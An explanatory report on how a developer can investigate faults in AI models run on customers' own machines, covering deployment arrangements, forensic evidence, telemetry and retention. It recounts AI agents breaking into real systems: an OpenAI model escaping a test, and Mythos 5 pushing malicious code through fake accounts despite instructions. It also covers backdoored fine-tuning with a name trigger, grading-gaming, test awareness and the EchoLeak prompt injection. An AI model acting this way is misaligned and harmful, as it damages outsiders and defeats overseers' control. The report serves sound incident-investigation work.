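# Who can compel access to a customer-held AI model when its developer needs to investigate a fault

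## What is a customer-held model, and why would its developer need access to it?

A customer-held AI model is one whose weights run on machines that its developer does not control. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and released or licensed it, and the customer is the organisation, such as a bank, a hospital or a ministry, that runs it for its own purposes. European law calls them the "provider" and the "deployer". A customer may hold a model under a paid licence or may have downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy, usually under a public licence.

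Many customers then adapt the model. They write standing instructions for it, connect it to their own databases, and sometimes fine-tune it, which means training the developer's release (the base model) further on data they choose. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights or adds a small set of new ones, producing a model the developer has never seen.

Eventually, one of these models will do something its developer did not expect and cannot yet explain, which we call an anomaly whether or not it causes harm. The cause may lie in the base model, in the fine-tuning, or in the settings and data around the model. A fault in the base model probably affects other customers' copies too, and the developer is best placed to repair it, while a fault in the fine-tuning may affect only one customer. To tell these causes apart, the developer usually needs logs, settings or altered weights that only the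 customer has.

In a hypothetical case, a bank licenses a base model, fine-tunes it on its own records of client meetings, and runs it on its own servers to advise savers. After some months, the model starts steering clients towards a savings product with high charges and poor returns. When the developer hears about this, it asks for the logs and a copy of the fine-tuned weights, but the bank refuses. The bank's reasons are reasonable, because the logs contain clients' financial details, the fine-tuning reflects how the bank does business, and the developer may use the evidence to blame the bank. The developer's request is also reasonable, because it has other customers using the same base model and cannot tell whether to warn them.

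### Where a model can run

How much the developer can find out unaided depends mostly on where the weights sit. These are the usual arrangements, in order of falling developer control:

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who holds the logs | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer, including versions fine-tuned there | Developer, for as long as it retains them; customer, if it saves its own | Developer |
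| Third-party cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company, if it retains any; customer, if it saves its own | Cloud company; developer only through its contract with that company |
| Customer's own cloud account | Customer, on rented machines | Customer | Customer, or the cloud company that rents out the machines |
| On-premise servers | Customer, though a vendor may seal or operate the machines | Customer | Customer, and sometimes a vendor from a distance |
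| Air-gapped network | Customer | Customer | Customer; developer has at most a right to demand it |
| Public download | Anyone who wants a copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

On the developer's own service, the customer sends prompts over the internet and gets answers back. If the bank had fine-tuned its model there, the altered weights would already be on the developer's machines and the refusal would matter much less. However, the company that sells a service may not be the one that runs it. In May 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) began selling Claude Platform on AWS. Customers buy it through their AWS accounts, but AWS (2026) explained that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, operates it and processes the data outside AWS's security boundary.

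Amazon Bedrock, another AWS product, is a true third-party cloud. AWS runs the model that Anthropic delivers, and Anthropic cannot enter the accounts where it runs. Strictly, this is also a customer-held model, since the developer does not control the machines, but the developer has to ask both the cloud company and the customer for evidence. The evidence the cloud company holds varies by model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive them. AWS retains nothing from the older Claude Opus 4.8.

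The developer briefly had more access. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to share data with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model developers (InfoQ, 2026). AWS now labels that sharing mode "legacy" and passes no content to developers. Customers' dislike of being monitored can evidently change the terms quite quickly.

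When a model runs in the customer's own cloud account, the vendor supplies the software and then has little further involvement. Cohere's *Private Deployment* describes how the Canadian developer gives the customer a licence key to download its models as containers, or ready-to-run software packages. The customer can copy these inside its own network, so the running model needs no outside connection. Cancelling the key would block further downloads but would not, by itself, affect a copy already running. In *Private deployments*, Cohere promises that it has "zero access" to the data its customers process. PTC, an industrial software company, divides responsibilities similarly for its customer-hosted AI product. Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, PTC supplies software, patches and diagnostic procedures. The customer keeps the logs, applies the patches, coordinates incidents and reviews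 them afterwards, so by default it does the investigating.

On-premise servers stand in the customer's own building, but the customer may not control them. On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that Claude would run inside customers' own data centres for the first time. The customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment. In *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), Amazon also promises "Zero Operator Access", a design that keeps AWS's own operators out of the customer's data. It promises that Anthropic, which doesn't operate the equipment, will have no access to customer content either.

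In Google's version, the customer buys a server built to Google's exact specification, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The Gemini model runs inside confidential virtual machines, whose contents even the server's owner cannot ordinarily read. The server must send Google a constant "heartbeat" signal over the internet. If the signal fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud.

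An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside, so no heartbeat is possible. Staff download the software elsewhere and carry it in on a portable drive, as described in Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced that Google sells Gemini in both air-gapped and connected forms. When a model is available as a public download, the developer may have no customer relationship with the people who hold the weights, and often does not know who they are. It also cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, as the privacy-technology non-profit OpenMined points out in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*.

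### Why customers want to hold models

Secrecy is the main concern for most of these customers. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days, and a consultant told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". Some executives fear that their methods will leak to competitors, or that the AI companies will build rival products. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they do not train on business customers' data, but security specialists told Forlini that a developer could learn a good deal about a customer's operations without training on that data.

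Some customers have little choice about keeping a model on their own premises. Law firms in Brazil owe their clients strict confidentiality, and many need client data to stay in their own data centres, according to a legal software company that AWS quotes. The Turkish bank Akbank must follow local rules on where its data is kept. Amazon lists Akbank among the organisations "looking to" run Claude on-premise, while *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as already doing so. A real bank in that position is much like the invented one, and it could refuse a developer's request in good faith because it thinks the law forbids it to agree.

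One reason for a company to hold its own model is independence, which people in the industry now call "AI sovereignty". *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) defines this as an organisation's ability to control its AI infrastructure, data, models and governance policies instead of relying entirely on outside providers. A company that holds its own model is less exposed if the model's vendor disappears or changes its terms, as Falconer (2026) argues from the position of a data-infrastructure vendor in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*.

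Cost is the weakest reason for a customer to hold its own model. Open-weight models are getting cheaper, and some organisations already own data-centre space and power they would like to use. But the customer also has to buy servers, storage and networking gear and find engineers who can run them, and *Running on-premise in an agentic world* (Gates, 2026) dismisses the approach as costly, slow and quickly outdated. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the advisory firm Optiv, described the arrangement to Forlini as "trading control for responsibility", and the customer has to meet that responsibility when an anomaly occurs.

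An incident in July 2026 involved several of these motives. Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems. To reconstruct what the agent had done, the company needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models on their developers' own services, but the safeguards there blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker data nor any credentials mentioned in it left the company's environment. The company now advises other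 defenders to have a capable local model ready before an incident, though it adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

This incident is a very strong case for customer-held models, but it also shows how little the developer can learn about a fault. If GLM-5.2 had mistaken real damage for decoy activity, Z.ai would have had no way of noticing. To find the cause, it would have needed the prompts, which contained the attack log and the stolen credentials that Hugging Face was glad to have kept on its own systems. OpenMined adds that the attacking agent was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped an internal test. Hugging Face learned this only when OpenAI chose to publish it, five days after Hugging Face's own disclosure. Hugging Face could not inspect that model, and OpenAI, which could, had none of Hugging Face's logs.

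### What "access" and "compel" can mean

A developer that asks for access may want the customer to tell it what data was used for fine-tuning, which settings were changed, and when the trouble began. It may want the logs, which record what people asked the model and how it responded. It may want to put its own test questions to the running model, which the bank could allow without opening any client's file. Or it may want a copy of the weights. That is the hardest request to grant, because the developer could then study the model on its own machines and the bank could never be sure of getting the copy back. These kinds of evidence reveal different things about a fault, and a customer that refuses one may agree to another, so a bank's initial refusal is usually open to negotiation.

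"Compel" also covers several different powers. A developer can enforce a contract by suing or threatening to end the licence, but only against someone who signed the contract, and only for what that person promised. A court can order a party to a lawsuit, and sometimes an outsider, to produce evidence, but generally only after somebody has sued. A regulator can demand information under a statute and fine those who refuse, but the evidence goes to the regulator, so the bank could be forced to disclose its logs without the developer ever seeing them.

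A power to shut down a model is also different from a power to inspect it. Google's heartbeat can stop a model in a customer's building, but stopping it doesn't explain why it misbehaved. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, only the customer may use a Google model that it has fine-tuned, and Google may not access that model, even after the agreement ends, unless the customer authorises it. Yet Google may immediately suspend or terminate the customer's use on certain grounds, including security lapses and suspected work on a competing product. (Google can't enforce this remotely across an air gap, so it depends on the customer to comply.) The terms do require the customer to cooperate with investigations into one sort of fault, security breaches. These are defined as incidents in which someone gains unauthorised access to the software or models,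 or in which the software or models are lost, destroyed or altered, so a model that gives savers bad advice would not qualify.

When the subscription ends, the customer must delete all copies of the software, which under the same terms include any fine-tuned model the customer has exported. A developer that used its strongest right, ending the subscription, in response to a misbehaving model could end up requiring the customer to delete the evidence it needs to investigate the fault.

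The developer may nonetheless have to answer to a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models, require corrective measures and impose fines. OpenMined notes that this applies to open releases as well as hosted services. A developer with other customers on the same base model also has its own reason to find out what happened at the bank. But a reason to investigate, or even a legal duty, does not necessarily give the developer a right to access the bank's model. This report therefore examines who can compel the bank to give access, how much, and to whom.

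## What does an investigation need that only the customer holds?

The bank's refusal matters only to the extent that the bank holds evidence the developer cannot get elsewhere. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) divides an investigation into four steps: collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the findings. It argues that an investigator's level of access limits all four. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the training records. Grey-box access covers records of the model in use, such as logs and settings, but not the model itself. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs.

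| Step | White box | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Everything, including weights and training data | Logs, prompts, document store, tool records, settings | Inputs, outputs, timing |
| Preserve | Sign and copy weights and data; record the model's lineage | Copy the document store, logs and settings before they change | Transcripts, timestamps, reported version number |
| Analyse | Trace behaviour to training examples; compare weights; inspect the model's internal activity | Match logs to answers; replay conversations on the parts within reach | Ask test questions; build an imitation of the model and study that |
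| Report | A causal account that others can reproduce | A partial reconstruction, stated as probabilities | Low-confidence findings about behaviour |

The paper's running case is very close to the bank example. A financial advisory firm uses another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. In this case the developer holds the fine-tuned weights and the fine-tuning data, so it can trace the steering to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, working from its logs, reaches medium confidence, and an outside regulator reaches low confidence.

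If the model moves onto the customer's servers, the developer is in a much worse position to investigate. Our bank's developer has white-box access to the base model, but the fine-tuned model is the one that misbehaved. The developer has less than black-box access to that model, because it can't even see the answers. The bank has all the grey-box evidence, the fine-tuned weights and the data used to produce them. It lacks the base model's training records, and probably the staff who could use them.

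### Collecting and preserving the evidence

Investigators of ordinary computer crime first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems and list nine layers of evidence, from the shortest-lived to the most stable. The last column applies their list to the bank.

| Layer | How long it lasts | Who holds it in the bank example |
|---|---|---|
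| 1. Memory of the AI chips | Until the next request, or less | Bank |
| 2. Context window: everything the model received for one answer | Until the answer is finished, unless the bank logs it | Bank |
| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | Moments, unless the bank is recording it | Bank |
| 4. Working memory of the server | While the software runs | Bank |
| 5. Logs of requests and answers | As long as the bank keeps them | Bank |
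| 6. Document store that the model consults | Until someone edits it | Bank |
| 7. Records of the model's tool use, and any memory it keeps | Depends on the software | Bank |
| 8. Weights | Stable | Base: both. Fine-tuned: bank |
| 9. Training data and records | Stable | Base: developer. Fine-tuning: bank |

By the time the developer hears of the anomaly, the first four layers are gone unless the bank was already recording them. Only the bank holds the next three. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the most stable and revealing evidence usually stays with the developer, out of reach of whoever the fault first affects. When the bank fine-tunes the model on its own servers, it holds much of that evidence instead.

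*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the logs an investigator would want. They include the standing instructions, the users' prompts, any outside information the model fetched, its reasoning traces (the working it writes out before it answers), and its answers and actions. The paper also lists records from the software around the model, the model's exact version, and settings such as the random seed, so that someone can re-run the conversation. It recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer where an AI agent helps people make financial decisions. A bank that runs its own model decides what to log and for how long, and may have kept very little.

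If the bank says it has searched its logs and found nothing, the developer still needs to know how it searched, because even an honest search of complete logs can miss an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic, which held its own records, scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed those transcripts only while assembling material for METR, a non-profit evaluator. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

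The bank should preserve the evidence urgently, because staff will naturally respond to an anomaly in ways that destroy it, such as correcting the documents, undoing a change of settings, or retraining the model. Before they do, the bank should copy the documents, settings and model, and compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This is the easiest request for a reluctant customer to grant, since the bank doesn't have to hand anything over.

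A hash shows that nobody has altered a file since the bank computed it, but not that the file is the model that was advising savers in March. To establish that, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an answer to the model version, settings and documents behind it. They have in mind an outside investigator who discovers that the developer has already updated the model. But when the model runs on the bank's servers, the bank can replace it without telling anyone, and the developer cannot check.

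### Telling rival causes apart

The natural way to analyse the anomaly is to rerun one recorded conversation in which the model steered a client, then replace one part of the system at a time. By itself, the developer can supply only the base model.

If the fault is in the base model, then the base model should steer the client too when given the same conversation, documents and settings. The developer has the base weights and the training records, but it doesn't have the conversation it needs to run this test. Even if the developer finds the fault, it may not be able to explain it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI, with all its own records available, could only suggest that several changes which had each looked beneficial may have combined badly.

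Bad fine-tuning data would leave the opposite pattern: the fine-tuned model would steer clients, and the base model, given the same inputs, would not. The bank could confirm this by finding the client-meeting records that favour the product, retraining without them, and checking that the steering stops. The records need not be malicious, since the bank's advisers may simply have sold a lot of this product for years. Only the bank holds this evidence, apart from the base model, which the developer also has.

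The fault may also lie in the document store. If the model looks up product details before it answers, and someone has entered the wrong charges, even a sound model will recommend the wrong product. To check this, investigators need the passage the model retrieved for each bad answer and the store's editing history, and again the bank holds both. If the store is at fault, correcting the passage should stop the steering without changing the weights. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case, the firm tests a suspicious entry in its document store and finds that the entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour, which counts against this explanation.

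An injected prompt is text that someone plants in material the model reads, such as an email or an uploaded statement, and that the model follows as an instruction. To confirm one, an investigator needs the context window for the bad answer, which exists only if the bank logged it. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since repaired, hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues had only the public record, without the context window, and could not tell whether the model had misidentified the instructions as the user's own or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two failures would probably need different repairs.

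Wrong settings are the easiest cause to check. Someone may have told the model to favour the bank's own products. In May 2025 a change to the standing instructions of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Investigators could use the bank's change log to check whether the steering began on the day of a similar edit, and restoring the old instructions should end it. If the edit was deliberate, the model is working as the bank intended and there is no technical fault, although the savers would still have a complaint.

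These causes can also combine. An injected prompt succeeds because the malicious text arrived and the filters let it through, so Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain of causes. In the replacement test, such a fault disappears when the investigator removes either cause.

The bank could run most of these tests alone, and needs the developer mainly to explain and repair a fault in the base model. The developer can't find out whether there is such a fault without the bank's help.

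### What the altered weights and the training data can show

If the bank hands over the fine-tuned weights, the developer can subtract the base weights from them. A difference of zero everywhere would rule out fine-tuning as the cause of the fault. Otherwise, the difference shows where training changed the model and by how much, and it helps establish that the bank's model descends from the developer's. If the bank fine-tuned by adding a small set of new weights, as the common method LoRA does, that set is the difference.

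But the difference is a very long list of unlabelled numbers. It doesn't show which client meeting pushed a number up, or whether a change affects savings advice. The size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how much it matters. Subtraction also removes whatever the two models have in common, including any fault that was already in the base model. Documents, injected prompts and settings are not in the weights, so the comparison cannot detect those either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun class weight comparison among the techniques that give indications of a cause and not automatic proof, because the results are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Running both models on the same conversations is usually more informative, but that again requires the conversations.

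The developer might ask to read the fine-tuning data instead, but that can fail too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They instructed one copy of the model to answer only in German, gave it prompts containing the name Michael, and collected 5,000 lists of numbers it wrote, which contain no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts with other names or none. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so extra training was not the reason.

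The proposed explanation is that in the first 5,000 examples the name and the number task always occur together, so training cannot separate them. It attaches the German habit to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The harmless lists have the task without the habit, so the name is left as the only thing that predicts it. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the name:

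L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity of the clean examples to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly the original model counts against learning the trait from the task and from the name, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to about 76%. Adding unrelated examples, for which q is 0, does not change L.

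The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though it was weaker. Clarke and colleagues trained models on examples of gaming the grading of small tasks, under a standing instruction to do so. They then asked the models general questions and counted misaligned answers, roughly those that are harmful or hostile to people's interests. Under that instruction, the model gave 4.3% misaligned answers before this training and 6.7% after training on the gaming examples alone. A model trained on a mix in which four-fifths of the examples were ordinary helpful answers gave 15.7% under the same instruction, but only 4.5% under an ordinary one.

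The experiment closest to the bank's case trained a model on risky financial advice. With only that data, the model became misaligned on every kind of prompt, which a tester would notice quickly. When the team added a trigger and some general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only on prompts containing the trigger.

A bank might reasonably offer the developer a sample of its client records, or check each branch's records separately. If this effect were at work, both checks could find nothing wrong. The developer would need all the records together, or the model trained on them. However, these experiments used small language models and deliberately poisoned data. It is an open question whether a company's own records could produce the same effect by accident.

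### Reproducing a fault without the logs

Now suppose the bank lets the developer put questions to the fine-tuned model but keeps the logs to itself. How many questions would it take to see the fault? If the fault occurs in a fraction p of conversations, one test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs that last number to be no more than 0.05, which gives

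n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

or about 3/p when p is small. A fault that occurs once in 100 conversations takes 299 tests, and one that occurs once in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

A developer can easily run 30,000 automated tests, but that number is enough only if test questions set off the fault as often as real conversations do. Suppose the model steers clients only when they mention an inheritance and already hold a particular account. If the developer's invented clients have that combination a tenth as often as the bank's real ones, the developer needs 300,000 tests. If they never have it, testing won't reveal the fault. The German-speaking model is an extreme case, because a tester who never typed "Michael" would have seen nothing wrong with it.

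With the customer's logs, the developer can replay a conversation that went wrong, so it needs far fewer tries to reproduce the fault. If the fault recurs in one replay out of five, 14 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can show. If the developer puts 30,000 realistic questions to its base model and sees no steering, a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 or more is unlikely. But this test would have about a three-in-four chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and a bank that holds a million conversations a year would have about ten such cases.

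### An incident that two organisations investigated

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate an anomaly with similarly divided evidence. AISI was a tester rather than a customer, but it ran the exercise in its own research environment and kept the records, while the developer had the training information.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists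 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI also searched around 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

One possible cause was a misconfigured task prompt. AISI found that it had made this error in a number of runs, which made the exercise seem to have no solution within its limits. But the records also included runs in which the agent had the correct instructions and still overstepped, so the misconfiguration could not be the whole explanation. A developer without those records would have had to take AISI's word for both facts.

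Another possible cause was that Mythos 5 didn't have enough information to know that the maintainer was a real person. To test this, the AISI team went back to the point in the transcript just before the model submitted its code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, a model works from a running summary of what it has done so far. The team added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They then let the model continue, using a simulator to produce the outside world's responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would hurt anyone.

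After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So missing information does not explain the behaviour. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm. This suggests the problem is wider than one model or one developer.

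These replays required AISI's transcript and a model running with its full reasoning visible and its cyber safeguards switched off. The transcripts contained sensitive information, so AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read them in full and a larger group could read redacted versions. AISI also promised to share them with METR for an independent review. A bank and its model's developer could adopt much the same arrangement if the bank was willing.

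The last step is to report the findings. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case, the advisory firm grades each claim by the access that supports it. It gives high confidence to claims about the poisoned fine-tuning, medium to claims about what happened in deployment, and low to claims about the outward behaviour, because the model has since changed. A developer that the bank has shut out could make only low-confidence claims about the fine-tuned model.

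AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. AISI reports unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports them in nine of 43, because it counts only the runs with Anthropic's own model. The tenth was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

They do disagree about why Anthropic's newer models behave better, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. In 100 simulated scenarios that AISI built after the incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Better training could explain the difference, but so could awareness of being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models'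 reasoning mentioned this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations. They suspect that Mythos 5's training favoured completing the task, but call their evidence indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

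## What can the developer see without asking?

Some installed software automatically sends data, called telemetry, back to its maker. If the bank's model has been doing this, the developer has some evidence before any dispute over access, and the bank can't withhold it. In most current products, though, the developer would have very little data, and often nothing about what the model said.

### How telemetry leaves the customer's machines

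vLLM, a free program for running open-weight models, is a good example because its makers publish what it sends. The sample record in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* has 26 entries, including the cloud company, the number and type of AI chips, the software version, the model's architecture and various settings. The program sends the record to the vLLM team and keeps a copy in a file that the customer can read. A customer can stop this by changing one setting or creating an empty file with a particular name.

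Filtering works best before data leaves the customer's systems, because afterwards the customer has to trust the recipient. TRL, a library for fine-tuning models, sends one short message each time someone sets up a training run. The message reports the training method and the model's architecture, but Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* explains that TRL replaces the name of any custom or private architecture with "other".

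Both messages go to the software's maintainer, which is usually not the organisation that trained the model. Even if the model's developer received the vLLM record, it would learn little about a fault. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change a model's architecture, so a healthy copy and the bank's faulty one could produce identical records.

Vendors differ in how much control they give customers over data collection. vLLM sends data unless the customer opts out. NVIDIA's *Observability*, the manual for a self-hosted protein-search service, describes telemetry that stays off until the customer turns it on and covers only basics such as hardware type and software version. Microsoft says that Azure Local, a platform for running its cloud software on a customer's premises, sends data only while the customer keeps it registered. On Google's on-premise Gemini server, logging is always on.

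### What each kind of data could reveal

A vendor can use a licence check to see that a copy exists and whether the customer has paid for it. Teable, which makes software that companies can host themselves, may collect the licence number, the seat limit, the software version, usage counts and a scrambled version of the machine's name. With a similar check on AI models, a developer would see who is running which version. This would show whom to warn about a known fault, but it can't reveal a new one. Cohere's licence key works only at download, so it shows what a customer downloaded but not what the customer still runs.

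Crash and performance data show whether the system is working. Text Generation Inference, another program for running models, reports when it starts and stops, according to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*. Unless the customer opts out, it also reports the type of any error and the program steps that led to it. The measurements Google Cloud lists for its on-premise Gemini server include requests, unique users, failures, response times, the length of prompts and answers, and the temperature of each chip. These could reveal a failing chip. They might also show when settings changed, because a long new standing instruction would lengthen every prompt from then on.

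Token counts would probably not reveal the bank's problem. Suppose the model holds a million conversations a year, and its answers average 400 tokens (word fragments) with a standard deviation of 200. If it steers one client in a hundred, in answers 20% longer than usual, the average grows by 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 tokens. Chance alone would move the average from one month to the next by about 200 × √(2/83,000), or 1 token, so nobody would notice the increase. If the model steered one client in ten, the average would grow by a noticeable 8 tokens, but a new product leaflet in the document store could have the same effect.

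Counts of safety-filter triggers would be more informative about misuse. A safety filter is a separate check that flags or blocks certain content, such as requests for malware, and a sudden rise in flags may mean that someone is attacking the model. But even a very poor recommendation of a legal savings product would not normally trigger one. The count also depends on the filter staying on. Under the Google Cloud terms for air-gapped systems, a customer that disables or modifies the filters, where the service permits this, is solely responsible for the output. If the count fell to zero, the developer would need to know whether the model had improved or the customer had turned the filter off. Google's list of measurements for its connected server includes failed responses but has no separate count of filter triggers.

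Prompt content (what people asked and how the model answered) is the only telemetry that would show the steering directly, and it is also what the bank most wants to keep private.

### What current products send

PTC's *Secure Deployment* covers PTC's customer-hosted AI product, Codebeamer AI. The table compares it with four other arrangements.

| Product | What reaches the model's developer by default | What the customer can switch off | How long the data is kept |
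|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 on AWS's Bedrock | No prompts or answers; AWS holds them | Retention, but only with approval | Up to 30 days, at AWS |
| PTC's Codebeamer AI, customer-hosted | PTC, the vendor, receives nothing; Microsoft's policies govern the OpenAI model behind it | Its own monitoring | As long as the customer chooses |
| Google Cloud's Gemini server, connected | A heartbeat; usage and hardware data go to the customer's project on Google's cloud | Neither the heartbeat nor the logging | No period given |
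| Google Cloud's air-gapped system | Nothing over a network | Nothing to switch off | Data stays on site |
| vLLM with an open-weight model | Nothing; the vLLM team receives the hardware record | All of it | No period given |

PTC's software normally stores no prompts or answers, and its designers tried to keep both out of the logs. This protects privacy well, but unless the customer adds its own recording, there may be no record of the conversations left to investigate. PTC warns that some sensitive data may still appear in error logs, so the customer has to guard those logs even though they may be of little use for an investigation.

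A developer can also promise "zero access" and still receive some usage reports. When customers use Cohere's models through another company's cloud, Cohere (2026) promises not to receive their data except in support cases, but it receives usage data such as volume, which its terms define as separate from customer data. Mistral AI (2026), a French developer, requires customers who run its products on their own machines under a usage limit to email a usage count every quarter. These figures help with billing, and a developer might notice from them that a customer had doubled its use of a model, but not that the model was giving bad advice.

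The developer of an open-weight model may at least know who downloaded it. Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* says the company collects the username and email address of people who download its models from Hugging Face. The company gets no such record when one of them passes the file on.

### Zero-retention terms

Under zero data retention, the company running a model does not store prompts or answers after processing them. Some business customers had such terms until June, when Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most powerful models overrode them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the rule exists because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work, and each looks fairly harmless alone.

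Where Anthropic holds the data, its staff can't read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, for example after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

The rules on Bedrock depend on the model. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS retains only flagged traffic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme have zero retention for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that the 30-day rule will apply to them too, though under the programme's plans, they would be able to control the encryption keys and keep the data in their own cloud storage. This compromise is promising because the evidence would survive without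 leaving the customer's control.

If the bank had used a retained model on Bedrock, which keeps records for 30 days, a million conversations a year would leave about 82,000 on file. If one client in a hundred were steered, about 820 of these would show the fault, which is plenty to study. But if the steering began in March and the first complaint came in June, the March records would be gone, along with the best chance of matching the start of the fault to a particular change. AWS's automated checks look for abuse, so they would be unlikely to flag poor savings advice.

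Customers can also leave a data-sharing setting on by accident. Three days after Fable 5 first reached Bedrock in June, AWS withdrew it at Anthropic's request because of a US export-control directive. InfoQ advised teams that had turned on sharing for their whole account to use the model to restore the old setting. AWS has since brought Fable 5 back without the sharing, so a leftover permission now has no effect.

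### What remote attestation can prove

Remote attestation lets a developer check which software is running on a machine it can't enter. When the protected part of the machine starts, the processor computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the software in it. The developer's server then sends a random number. The processor returns the fingerprint and the number, signed with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of its own release. The random number prevents a customer from replaying an old answer.

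Google's on-premise Gemini server uses an Intel version of this system, and the heartbeat described earlier keeps the check going. According to Google Cloud, the customer must take out an Intel subscription and give Google the access keys.

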